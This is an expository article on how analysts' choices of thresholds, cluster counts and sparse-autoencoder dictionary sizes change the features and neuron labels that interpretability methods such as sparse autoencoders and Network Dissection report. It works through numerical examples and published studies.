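# How thresholds, cluster counts and dictionary sizes shape the features that interpretability methods find

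## How continuous activity is turned into named features

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it as well as its answers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on data. When it processes a picture or a sentence, every step produces numbers that can take any value within a range. Researchers turn these numbers into named findings: a neuron that detects horses, a feature for Arabic script, or a circuit (a small subset of the network's components and connections) that produces a certain behaviour. To do this, they have to choose how high a number must be to count as a detection, how many groups to sort a set of values into, or how many features to look for. Two competent analysts can choose differently because the network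 does not determine these choices.

### Activations, and neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it and passes the result through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore turns each input into 512 activations, which, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), like most of the field, calls this activation space. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and each of its layers produces one such vector per token.

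The geometry is useful because the next layer also works with weighted sums, so it can respond to a combination of forty neurons as easily as to a single neuron. A combination of neurons is a direction in the space, so a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, need not correspond to any one neuron. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions and that a feature's strength is how far the vector extends along its direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that do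 not lie along single lines.

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many respond to several, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Biological neurons can also be polysemantic. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" of neuroscience also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

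The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small networks. A network can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that have to carry three colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron's activation rises with red and falls with green and blue, so no single colour describes it. Some information is also lost, because a dark red (one third of full red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red with two thirds of green and of blue) both produce the point (1/3, 0). But if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point corresponds to only one combination. This condition is called sparsity, which means that few of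 the possible features are active on any one input.

Reading a feature back out remains imperfect. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the general formula for directions w of length one:

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summing over every j other than i.

Here h is the activation vector and xᵢ is the true amount of feature i. The sum is interference from the other active features. In the colour example, the reading for red is r − g/2 − b/2. If only green is present, at full strength, red reads −1/2, and a rule that discards negative readings removes this false signal. But if red is at full strength and green is at 0.3, green reads 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the same rule discards green even though it is present. So even with two neurons, the cutoff affects which features appear.

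Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and receives four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training that minimises loss will therefore favour the mixed neuron, even though no overlapping directions are involved.

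### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's features are overlapping directions and only a few are active at a time, one can try to recover them by searching for a long list of directions from which a handful suffice to rebuild any given activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list from activations recorded in the network under study. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes m numbers:

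f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

The second half, the decoder, turns those numbers into an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Training determines the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the directions d, while the function σ sets most of the m numbers to zero. Each of the m elements is a latent, which consists of a detector and the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Many papers also call a latent a "feature", but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve that word for the concept that a latent may or may not capture. Their usage is safer when the correspondence between latents and concepts is in doubt.

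Training makes the following loss as small as it can, in the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalizes decompositions that use many latents, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of that penalty. With a fixed number of latents, a sparser description is usually less faithful, so reducing one term tends to increase the other. Early SAEs used the sum of the latents' activations for S (the L1 penalty) rather than a count of active latents, because tiny changes to the weights leave a count unchanged and so give training no slope to follow. The L1 penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as their number, which makes the values come out too low. It can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling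 the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

The analyst sets the dictionary's width and L0 before naming any latent. Width, or dictionary size, is the number of latents, m. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that everyone who trains an SAE has to choose an L0, either directly or by adjusting λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised case in which both properties matter, where the inputs are shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per form, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine has room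 for one latent per combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" when the dictionary is large enough to hold every combination.

What remains is σ, which settles which latents are on. Four versions are common:

- ReLU turns a latent on whenever the encoder's sum for it is above zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest sums on each input and turns everything else off.
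- BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest sums across a batch of B inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one, and after training a single global threshold replaces the ranking.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes on unchanged any value that exceeds it.

Suppose the encoder's sums for five latents are 3.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.7. For this same network activity, ReLU leaves four latents on, TopK with k = 2 leaves two, and JumpReLU leaves three if the third latent has a threshold of 0.3 and the others 0.5. Even when the thresholds are learned, the analyst still has a choice to make. To train them, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the missing slope from inputs within a narrow window around each threshold, and they had to choose the window's width.

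A low loss does not identify one dictionary as the right one. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no amount of training on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Zhao therefore calls an SAE a "feature proposal", which should then be tested for meaning and causal effect. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

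### From activations to a published sentence

The Arabic script latent found by Bricken and colleagues illustrates each step from continuous activity to a named feature. They recorded the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model on 8 billion tokens, then trained SAEs with various widths and penalties on these activations. They chose one run with 4,096 latents to inspect closely. Latent 3450 in that run was active mostly on text in Arabic script. Going from this observation to the claim that "the model has a feature for Arabic script" required several more decisions.

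One decision was what level of activation to count as a response. Arabic script made up 81% of all the tokens on which the latent was active, but 25% of those on which it was barely active and 98% of those with an activation above 5. Bricken and colleagues base their interpretation on the upper range, arguing that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. That is reasonable, but it means that the claim that the latent responds to Arabic script is cleanest above a cutoff of about 5. They also sorted the activations into intervals to look at examples from each, which required choosing the number of intervals.

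Another question was how many latents make up the Arabic feature. Latent 3450 did not activate on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent specific to Arabic script activated instead. Whether the model has one Arabic feature or several related ones depends on how one groups the latents.

The next step relied less on such choices. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent's activation to zero and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. SAE training never uses the model's output, so an effect on that output is separate evidence that the latent is tied to what the model does, not just to a pattern in the text.

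Finally, they asked whether the feature was specific to one model. They trained a second model on the same data from a different random seed, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the latent whose activations correlated best with those of latent 3450. The best match had a correlation of 0.91, and they accepted it as the same feature. Because there is always a best match, this kind of comparison needs a threshold for how close a match must be. Leask and colleagues compare latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After exploratory analysis, they set the threshold at 0.7 for SAEs trained on one language model and at 0.4 for SAEs trained on another.

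Claims about circuits involve a further choice, because a method that ranks connections by importance needs a cutoff for which ones to keep. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) describes a circuit analysis as a list of eight choices, including a size threshold, a seed that selects the sample of prompts, and the level of detail of the final claim. A specification is one complete set of such choices. The table lists the numbers that recur across methods.

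| Number | What it settles | Direct effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cutoff | On which inputs a unit or latent counts as active | Fewer inputs count |
| Bins or clusters | How many kinds of response there are | More categories, each with fewer members |
| Width | How many latents the SAE can use | More directions to share out |
| Sparsity level (L0, set through k or λ) | How many latents describe one input | More latents per input |
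| Seed | The starting weights, or the sample of prompts | None: seeds have no order |
| Matching threshold | When two latents count as the same | Fewer matches, so more latents look new |
| Circuit size | How much of the network belongs to the explanation | More components and connections |

### What can happen when a number changes

If an analyst changes one of these numbers, repeats the work and gets a different sentence, how much the difference matters depends on how the two sentences are related.

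The new sentence may describe the same thing as the old one at a different level of detail. For example, a wider SAE might have separate latents for Persian and Urdu where a narrower one had a single latent for Arabic script. This is called feature splitting. If the finer sentence is true, so is the coarser one. Mahale nests the study's claims so that a finer one "refines rather than contradicts" a coarser one. A rough check for latents is to pool the inputs on which the narrow latents fire and compare the pool with the inputs on which the broad latent fired.

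A finding may also appear at one setting and vanish at another. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, and an SAE with few latents might well have no latent for it. That would not show that the network lacks the feature. Such a finding can stand if it is stated with its setting, such as the SAE's width or the cutoff used.

Contradictions between specifications are more serious. Some of Mahale's specifications attribute a language model's behaviour mainly to its early layers, while others attribute the same behaviour to its late layers, and neither result is a more detailed version of the other. Reporting the setting alongside the claim does little to help, because the claim was meant to be about the network. An analyst who wants to keep one result needs a reason to prefer the specification that produced it.

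The wording of a claim matters as much as the size of the change. When the dictionary in the coloured-shapes example grows from six latents to nine, "There is a latent for blue squares" becomes true, which adds a new finding. "The network represents blue" remains true, but blue is now split across latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. "The basic units of this network are single colours and single forms" conflicts with an equally literal reading of the larger dictionary, whose units are combinations of colour and form.

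## Activation thresholds and the concept a neuron is said to detect

Researchers were labeling single neurons with concepts such as "horse" and "airplane" well before sparse autoencoders came into use on language models. Much of that work goes back to Network Dissection, a method for image classifiers that a group at MIT introduced in 2017. It applies two fixed thresholds, keeping the top 0.5% of a unit's responses and requiring an overlap of at least 0.04 between those responses and a concept. Studies from 2025 still use both.

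### Network Dissection, step by step

The method applies to convolutional networks, in which a unit computes the same weighted sum at every patch of a picture. The unit's output for one picture is therefore a coarse grid of activations, called an activation map. Interpreting the map requires pictures in which the location of each concept is already known. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover the full picture. Software gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

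The analysis of one unit then goes as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of those positions. Each unit has its own T.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled picture by smooth interpolation, and mark the pixels where it reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask.
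4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's region, and divide by the pixels that lie in either. This is the intersection over union (IoU). Both counts run over all pictures that have at least one label of the concept's category.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's interpretability score is the number of different concepts its detectors detect. The 0.5% cutoff determines the mask, so changing it can alter which concept is selected. The 0.04 threshold is applied after that selection and can only accept or reject the concept.

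### How the cutoff changes the label

In an invented set of pictures, a horse covers 20 pixels and the colour brown covers 200. We apply two thresholds to a unit's activations.

| Cutoff | Active pixels | On the horse | On brown | IoU with "horse" | IoU with "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8/22 = 0.36 | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| Loose | 200 | 18 | 120 | 18/202 = 0.09 | 120/280 = 0.43 |

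The unit is a horse detector under the tight cutoff and a brown detector under the loose one, although the network is the same. Both descriptions are partly true, since the strongest responses fall mostly on the horse and the weaker ones fall on brown things in general.

Part of the flip is arithmetic. At the tight cutoff every active pixel is brown, but "brown" still scores only 0.05, because there are ten active pixels and two hundred brown ones. If the mask covers a fraction τ of all pixels and the concept a fraction c, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller fraction divided by the larger. Broden assigns every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. With a mask of 0.5%, its best possible IoU is roughly 0.055, barely above the threshold for a detector. With a mask of 4%, the limit rises to 0.44. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same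 change in mask size lowers the limit from 1 to 0.125. (These figures ignore the restriction to certain pictures in step 4, which changes the fractions somewhat.) A tight cutoff therefore puts common colours at a disadvantage regardless of the unit's behaviour.

The choice of IoU over simpler scores matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a neuron that fires only on cats and dogs. The labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, which here means the share of the neuron's active inputs to which a label applies. Only "pet" has perfect IoU, because IoU also penalises a label for applying to inputs on which the neuron is inactive. In the horse example, "brown" would have had the higher recall at the tight cutoff, by 10 pixels to 8. IoU is the better score for this purpose, but its penalty depends on the size of the mask, and so on the cutoff.

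Zhou and colleagues, who invented the method, ran this test on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. They varied the share of activations they kept from 0.25% to 4%. With looser cutoffs, more units received labels for colours and textures. With cutoffs tighter than 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects. For two units that they plotted in detail, the best matches at 0.5% were paintings and horses, but at loose cutoffs the best match for both was "brown".

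They defend the 0.5% cutoff by arguing that a tight cutoff brings out fine-grained selectivity. This is a sound reason to use it for telling units apart, since the loose cutoff gives the same label to two units that plainly differ. It is a weaker reason for calling one of them a horse detector without qualification, because their own plots show that the unit is also sensitive to brown. The test supports the narrower claim that, among Broden's concepts, horses overlap best with the top 0.5% of this unit's activations.

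A high cutoff also reduces false alarms. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports how often neurons with a given label activate on pictures that lack the concept. For "building", on images from Google, the rate was 43% when any activation above zero counted, and it fell to 12%, 2% and 0.2% at cutoffs of 20%, 40% and 60%. For "crosswalk", on a standard set of labelled scenes called ADE20K, it fell from 21% at the lowest cutoff to 3% at the highest. But raising the cutoff can only reduce the number of real buildings and crosswalks that count as detected, so saying that a neuron "detects buildings" means little without the cutoff and the rates of both false alarms and missed detections.

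### How little overlap 0.04 requires

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that an IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that the method's inventors set it without explanation. The best examples they display reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the architecture with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass 0.04 for any concept, about a quarter of the concepts are matched to a unit, and as many as 37 units share the label "airplane".

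How bad an IoU of 0.04 is depends on the size of the concept. If the concept covers 12.5% of all pixels, a unit whose active pixels all fall inside it scores 0.005/0.125, which is exactly 0.04. But if the concept covers only 0.5%, the same as the mask, a score of 0.04 means that fewer than 8% of the active pixels lie on the concept. That is still about fifteen times the share expected by chance, but few people would call such a unit a detector.

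Two results show that the labels are more than noise. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. With the same cutoff and threshold, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also asked people whether each unit's label described most of the image patches that activated it most strongly. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 71% of the votes were positive, compared with 91% for human-written descriptions, but the figure for texture labels was 39%. The raters saw only the top patches, so their votes support the labels only for the strongest activations.

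Raising the minimum IoU would not solve the problem. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) took a network trained to classify bird species and, as one comparison, labelled its units using ADE20K's images of ordinary scenes. Some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22, many times the usual threshold, although neither concept is relevant to the network's task. The overlap is real in those images, but it reflects how the network reacts to things outside its training, and a user who saw only the score would take it for a strong finding.

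Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it both overlaps with the concept and damages the network's use of the concept when removed. In a follow-up study by the Network Dissection group, removing units reduced performance on a class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument, because if the units duplicate one another, removing any one of them can do little harm even when removing all of them would do a lot.

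### Below the top of the range

In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method with Compositional Explanations, which replace the single concept with a logical formula such as "(cat OR car) AND white". A search builds the formula by adding, at each step, the concept and connective that raise the IoU most. The cutoff stayed at the top 0.5%, so the formulas describe the same small share of activity in more detail.

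La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, replaced the single cutoff with five activation ranges. For each unit, they divided all the non-zero activations into these ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. They mainly studied the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, using ADE20K to label its units.

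| Range of activations | Mean IoU of the best formula | Units with an unspecialised label | Predictions that change when the range is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The lowest activation ranges have the highest IoU, but their labels suggest that they are not the best explained. Most of these labels are unions of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", sometimes with a general concept like sky, and the same few recur from unit to unit. La Rosa and colleagues ran the whole procedure on untrained networks as a null baseline, since these have learned no concepts, and all five ranges received labels of this kind. These are the algorithm's default labels, which it produces when activations are effectively random, and a range that gets one counts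 as unspecialised. Its IoU can still be high, because a broad mask and a broad label overlap a good deal whatever the unit does. Averaged over its five ranges, the method has an IoU of 0.15, against 0.08 for Compositional Explanations, but most of that lead comes from the two lowest ranges, and the top range scores only 0.09.

The default labels belong to activations near zero. ResNet18's layer ends in a ReLU, so no activation is negative and the values near zero make up the lowest range. In a DenseNet161 layer without a ReLU, the values near zero fall in the middle range, which was unspecialised in 95% of units, compared with 5% for the range at either end.

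Above the default region, ResNet18 showed what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Lower activation ranges matched general concepts such as buildings and sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. One neuron matched streets in increasingly specific contexts as the ranges rose. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object where the stronger ones fell. Some of this pattern may come from the method, because enlarging a coarse activation map by smooth interpolation puts a rim of intermediate values around every peak, whatever the image contains.

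Labels may change with the activation range because the unit responds to different things in different ranges, or because the mask changes size. In a separate experiment on 100 units, La Rosa and colleagues widened the cutoff from the top 0.5% to the top 50% and found that colour labels became more common and object labels less common, much as the MIT group had. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), adds that scene labels also become less common. La Rosa and colleagues argue against the mask-size explanation on the grounds that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their labels move in opposite directions. This argument is not decisive, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and in Broden an average colour appears in 59,250 images and an average object in 491. Their stronger argument is that the mix of labels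 was different when they kept an equally large share of activations from the bottom of the range instead of the top, which mask size cannot explain.

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether weaker activations affect the network's output. Masking any one of the four upper ranges changed 12% to 14% of predictions, about as many as masking the top 0.5% (12.9%). Masking the lowest range changed nearly 10%. This is good evidence against treating everything below the cutoff as noise. It is weaker evidence of the ranges' relative importance, because they contain different numbers of activations and La Rosa and colleagues report no run that masks an equal number at random.

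Mu and Andreas inspected labels at the highest activations and judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that they fired for unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units over all five activation ranges and put the figure at about 85%, though they warn that the judgement is subjective and the numbers only indicative. One neuron's ranges matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. The counting rule also changed, since a neuron now counts as polysemantic unless the labels in all five ranges are related. If each range had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, the share of neurons with at least one mixed range would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A real neuron's ranges are not independent, but the calculation shows that checking five ranges instead of one could raise the figure from 31% to 85%. It is perhaps a firmer finding that the remaining 15% of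 neurons had a coherent description at every level of activation.

K-means does not determine the number of ranges, so five was a choice. With ten and fifteen ranges, most labels repeated across ranges, fewer than about 30% were new, and average scores dipped slightly. The extra ranges mostly subdivided the same responses, which is a reasonable argument for stopping at five on this kind of network.

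### Close contests between labels

Recent work suggests that the best label often beats the runner-up only narrowly, so a small change in procedure could change the result. There are so many possible formulas that earlier studies searched only a small part of them, keeping the five best candidates at each step (a beam search). *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU, given limits on length and structure. With the top 0.5% cutoff and Broden's overlapping concepts, the beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. Most of the corrected formulas involve different concepts. In a repeat on DenseNet161 with a broader range of high activations, the beam search again missed the best formula for more than 30% of units.

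Among the units where the two searches disagreed, average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161. The DenseNet161 average crossed 0.04, the cutoff below which La Rosa and Gilpin, like earlier researchers, regard a unit as uninterpretable. A better search can therefore make a unit count as interpretable with no change to the network, the pictures or the cutoff. It can also change what a formula means. The beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one unit, which implies that dining rooms suppress its response to ball pits. Ball pits and dining rooms never occur together in the data, so this implication can't be tested there. The optimal formula applies the exception only to flowers.

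The annotations also cause close contests between labels. In the open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced human outlines with those of a segmentation model, which marks where any concept named by the user appears in a picture. They then compared the labels for the same ResNet18 units. From the lowest of five activation ranges to the highest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of labels. Agreement is high in the lowest ranges partly because default labels are easy to reproduce. In the highest range, where researchers usually look, almost half the labels depended on whether humans or the model drew the outlines. Many of the disagreements are just different names for the same pattern, such as "CD player" and "video player". But 19% of the concepts they examined seldom or never appeared together in the pictures that activated the unit.

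### Counts and orderings

Claims about whole layers depend less on the threshold than claims about single units. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), for example, used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons of a ResNet-18 in *Concept-Monitor*, a system for following what neurons respond to during training. CLIP-Dissect needs no outlines because it relies on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A neuron counts as interpretable if its similarity to the best-matching word exceeds a threshold. Raising that threshold reduced the number of interpretable neurons, and at a high enough setting some layers had none. At most settings, though, later layers still had more interpretable neurons than earlier ones, and more labels for objects and scenes.

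That threshold serves the same purpose as Network Dissection's 0.04. It determines which labels are accepted but not which label wins, so its stability does not solve the problem of horses and brown. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that changing the IoU threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Either result could have been different, because a layer with many weak matches would lead at a low threshold and fall behind a layer with a few strong ones at a high threshold. The stable ranking therefore gives real information about the networks, which a raw count does not. The same caution applies to newer work such as *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which uses CLIP-Dissect on vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, and counts a neuron as labelled only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold.

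Khan and colleagues also repeated the analysis with two other labelling methods, one of them Network Dissection. The broad course of training looked the same each time, with simple patterns first and complex objects later. But Network Dissection labelled neuron 373 in the last block of layers "amphitheatre", whereas CLIP-Dissect had matched it to a texture.

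## Treating graded activations as on or off in language models

Sparse autoencoder latents seem to have a built-in cutoff at zero, because functions such as ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU set most of them to exactly zero on any one token. Researchers therefore usually count a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. This is less arbitrary than Network Dissection's top 0.5%, but it counts a value of 0.1 the same way as a value of 12. Weak and strong activations were very different for the Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, and only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated it were in Arabic script.

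### Precision and recall as the cutoff rises

Weak activations are unclear for two reasons. Other active features add small amounts of interference to a latent's sum, and some of these push it just above zero. Also, most tokens have nothing to do with any given concept, so even a small chance of a false alarm per token produces many false alarms. Suppose that a text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of them in medical passages, and that a latent has a positive value on 80 of the medical tokens and on 120 of the other 9,900. (The numbers are invented.)

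| Counts as active | Medical tokens | Other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Above 1 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Above 3 | 40 | 5 | 89% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Above 6 | 15 | 1 | 94% | 15% | 0.26 |

Precision is the share of active tokens that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent is active. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Raising the cutoff can only lower recall, but it usually raises precision. Someone who reads only the strongest examples sees the last row, where 15 of 16 tokens are medical, and cannot tell that 85 other medical tokens are missing.

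The best cutoff also depends on how common medical tokens are in the text. If they were ten times rarer and the latent responded to medical and other tokens as before, precision at a cutoff of 1 would fall from 75% to 23%, and the cutoff with the highest F1 would move from 1 to 3.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fired inside the documentation strings of Python code in the top seven deciles of its activation range, but in many contexts unrelated to code in the lower deciles. The latent came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. This transcoder used TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token, so the latent's weak activations were unclear even though they had passed that filter.

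Recall is harder to check than precision, because it requires knowing where the concept occurs. Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to tell activating passages from randomly chosen silent ones. One latent for "search" and related words got a perfect score, yet it was silent on several instances of those very words. Random passages seldom contain the concept, so this kind of test rarely catches a miss. (Absorption is one known cause of such misses.)

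Human annotations make both quantities measurable. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use them to evaluate SAEs for image models. The bird photographs have labels for 312 attributes, and the street and household scenes have labels for objects. They count a latent as on when its activation is above zero, and match each attribute to the latent with the highest F1, or to a small group of latents that counts as on if any member is on. They deliberately ignore magnitude because they regard a latent that means one thing at low values and another at high values as insufficiently disentangled, and want it to score badly.

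They also edited thousands of pictures to change one attribute, such as making a plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. This response was near zero for untrained SAEs, as it should be. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird pictures, however, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. A high F1 on photographs therefore did not guarantee that a latent would respond when its attribute changed. The response score also treats latents only as on or off, so if an edit removes the spots and the latent falls from 5 to 0.1, the score records no change.

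### Where in its range a concept lies

Two studies looked at the whole range of activations and disagreed about which part belongs to a concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) studied single neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using texts sorted into classes such as business, sports and world news. It ranked neurons by how strongly they activated for each class. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. Each neuron's activations for a class formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the average differed between classes.

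Haider and colleagues therefore assign a class a range of values within a neuron, covering values within 2.5 standard deviations of the class's average. To test the ranges, they set neurons to zero only when their values fell inside the range of one target class, and compared this with setting the same neurons to zero throughout. With Llama on news articles, both methods reduced accuracy on the target class by 93 percentage points, but accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with whole neurons zeroed and by 48 with only ranges zeroed. With GPT-2 on 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the drop on other classes was 15 points for whole neurons and 1.5 for ranges. With GPT-2 on news, however, zeroing ranges reduced the model's confidence on the other classes more than zeroing whole neurons did (0.22 against 0.16), though it reduced accuracy less.

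Their own rule suggests that the classes overlap substantially, although they describe the overlap as limited, at least for the highest-ranked neurons in later layers. If two classes have equally wide bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart, they would look well separated on a plot, but the range of the lower class would still contain 69% of the upper class's activations. To reduce that to 1%, the averages would have to be almost five standard deviations apart. The 48-point loss in Llama is consistent with this overlap, though zeroing 30% of a layer's neurons may do some damage regardless of which values are zeroed. The ranges also include nearly all of the target class's activations, so if the curves differ at all, one would expect equal damage to the target and less damage elsewhere. The experiment shows that magnitude carries information about the class, but it gives little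 support to the idea that each class has its own separate range.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors instead of neurons. A concept vector is a direction fitted to labelled examples, and a token's score is how far its activation vector extends along that direction. Many tokens that belong to a concept score no higher than tokens that do not. On pictures labelled by material and surface, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens outside the concept, even at the best layer.

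They then tested how well the scores show whether a concept occurs anywhere in a picture or text. They counted a concept as present if at least one token passed a cutoff, which they set so that a chosen share of the concept's own tokens would pass. For most concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, F1 was highest when only the top 5% to 10% of those tokens passed. With a cutoff tuned for each concept, F1 was 0.83 on a standard collection of everyday photographs, compared with 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present. On short texts labelled by emotion, it was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. With the share fixed at 10%, the method still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

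This preference for a strict cutoff comes partly from the rule itself, which needs only one token to pass. If a picture has 20 tokens that belong to a concept and each has a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 88% of the time, so the rule usually detects the concept even though it misses most of the tokens. False alarms add up in the same way. With 100 unrelated tokens, a 2% chance per token gives a false alarm in 87% of pictures, and the chance per token must fall to 0.1% to bring that figure below 10%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real figures would be less extreme. The best cutoff for deciding whether a concept is present somewhere in a picture is therefore stricter than the best cutoff for deciding which tokens it covers, and "the top 5% to 10%" applies only to the first decision.

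Goldberg and colleagues also explain the high tail by a mechanism within the network. They analyse an idealised attention head that both reads and writes a concept's direction. Attention heads move information between tokens, and this one multiplies the gap between any two tokens' scores by 1 + λγV, where γ and λ measure how strongly it reads and writes the concept and V is the average spread of the scores, weighted by the head's attention. When a few scores are well above the others, gaps near the top grow fastest. In the real models, disabling heads of this kind shrank the gap between the tail and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The tail is therefore not just an artefact of where the analyst set the threshold, although the theory assumes an initial imbalance between tokens.

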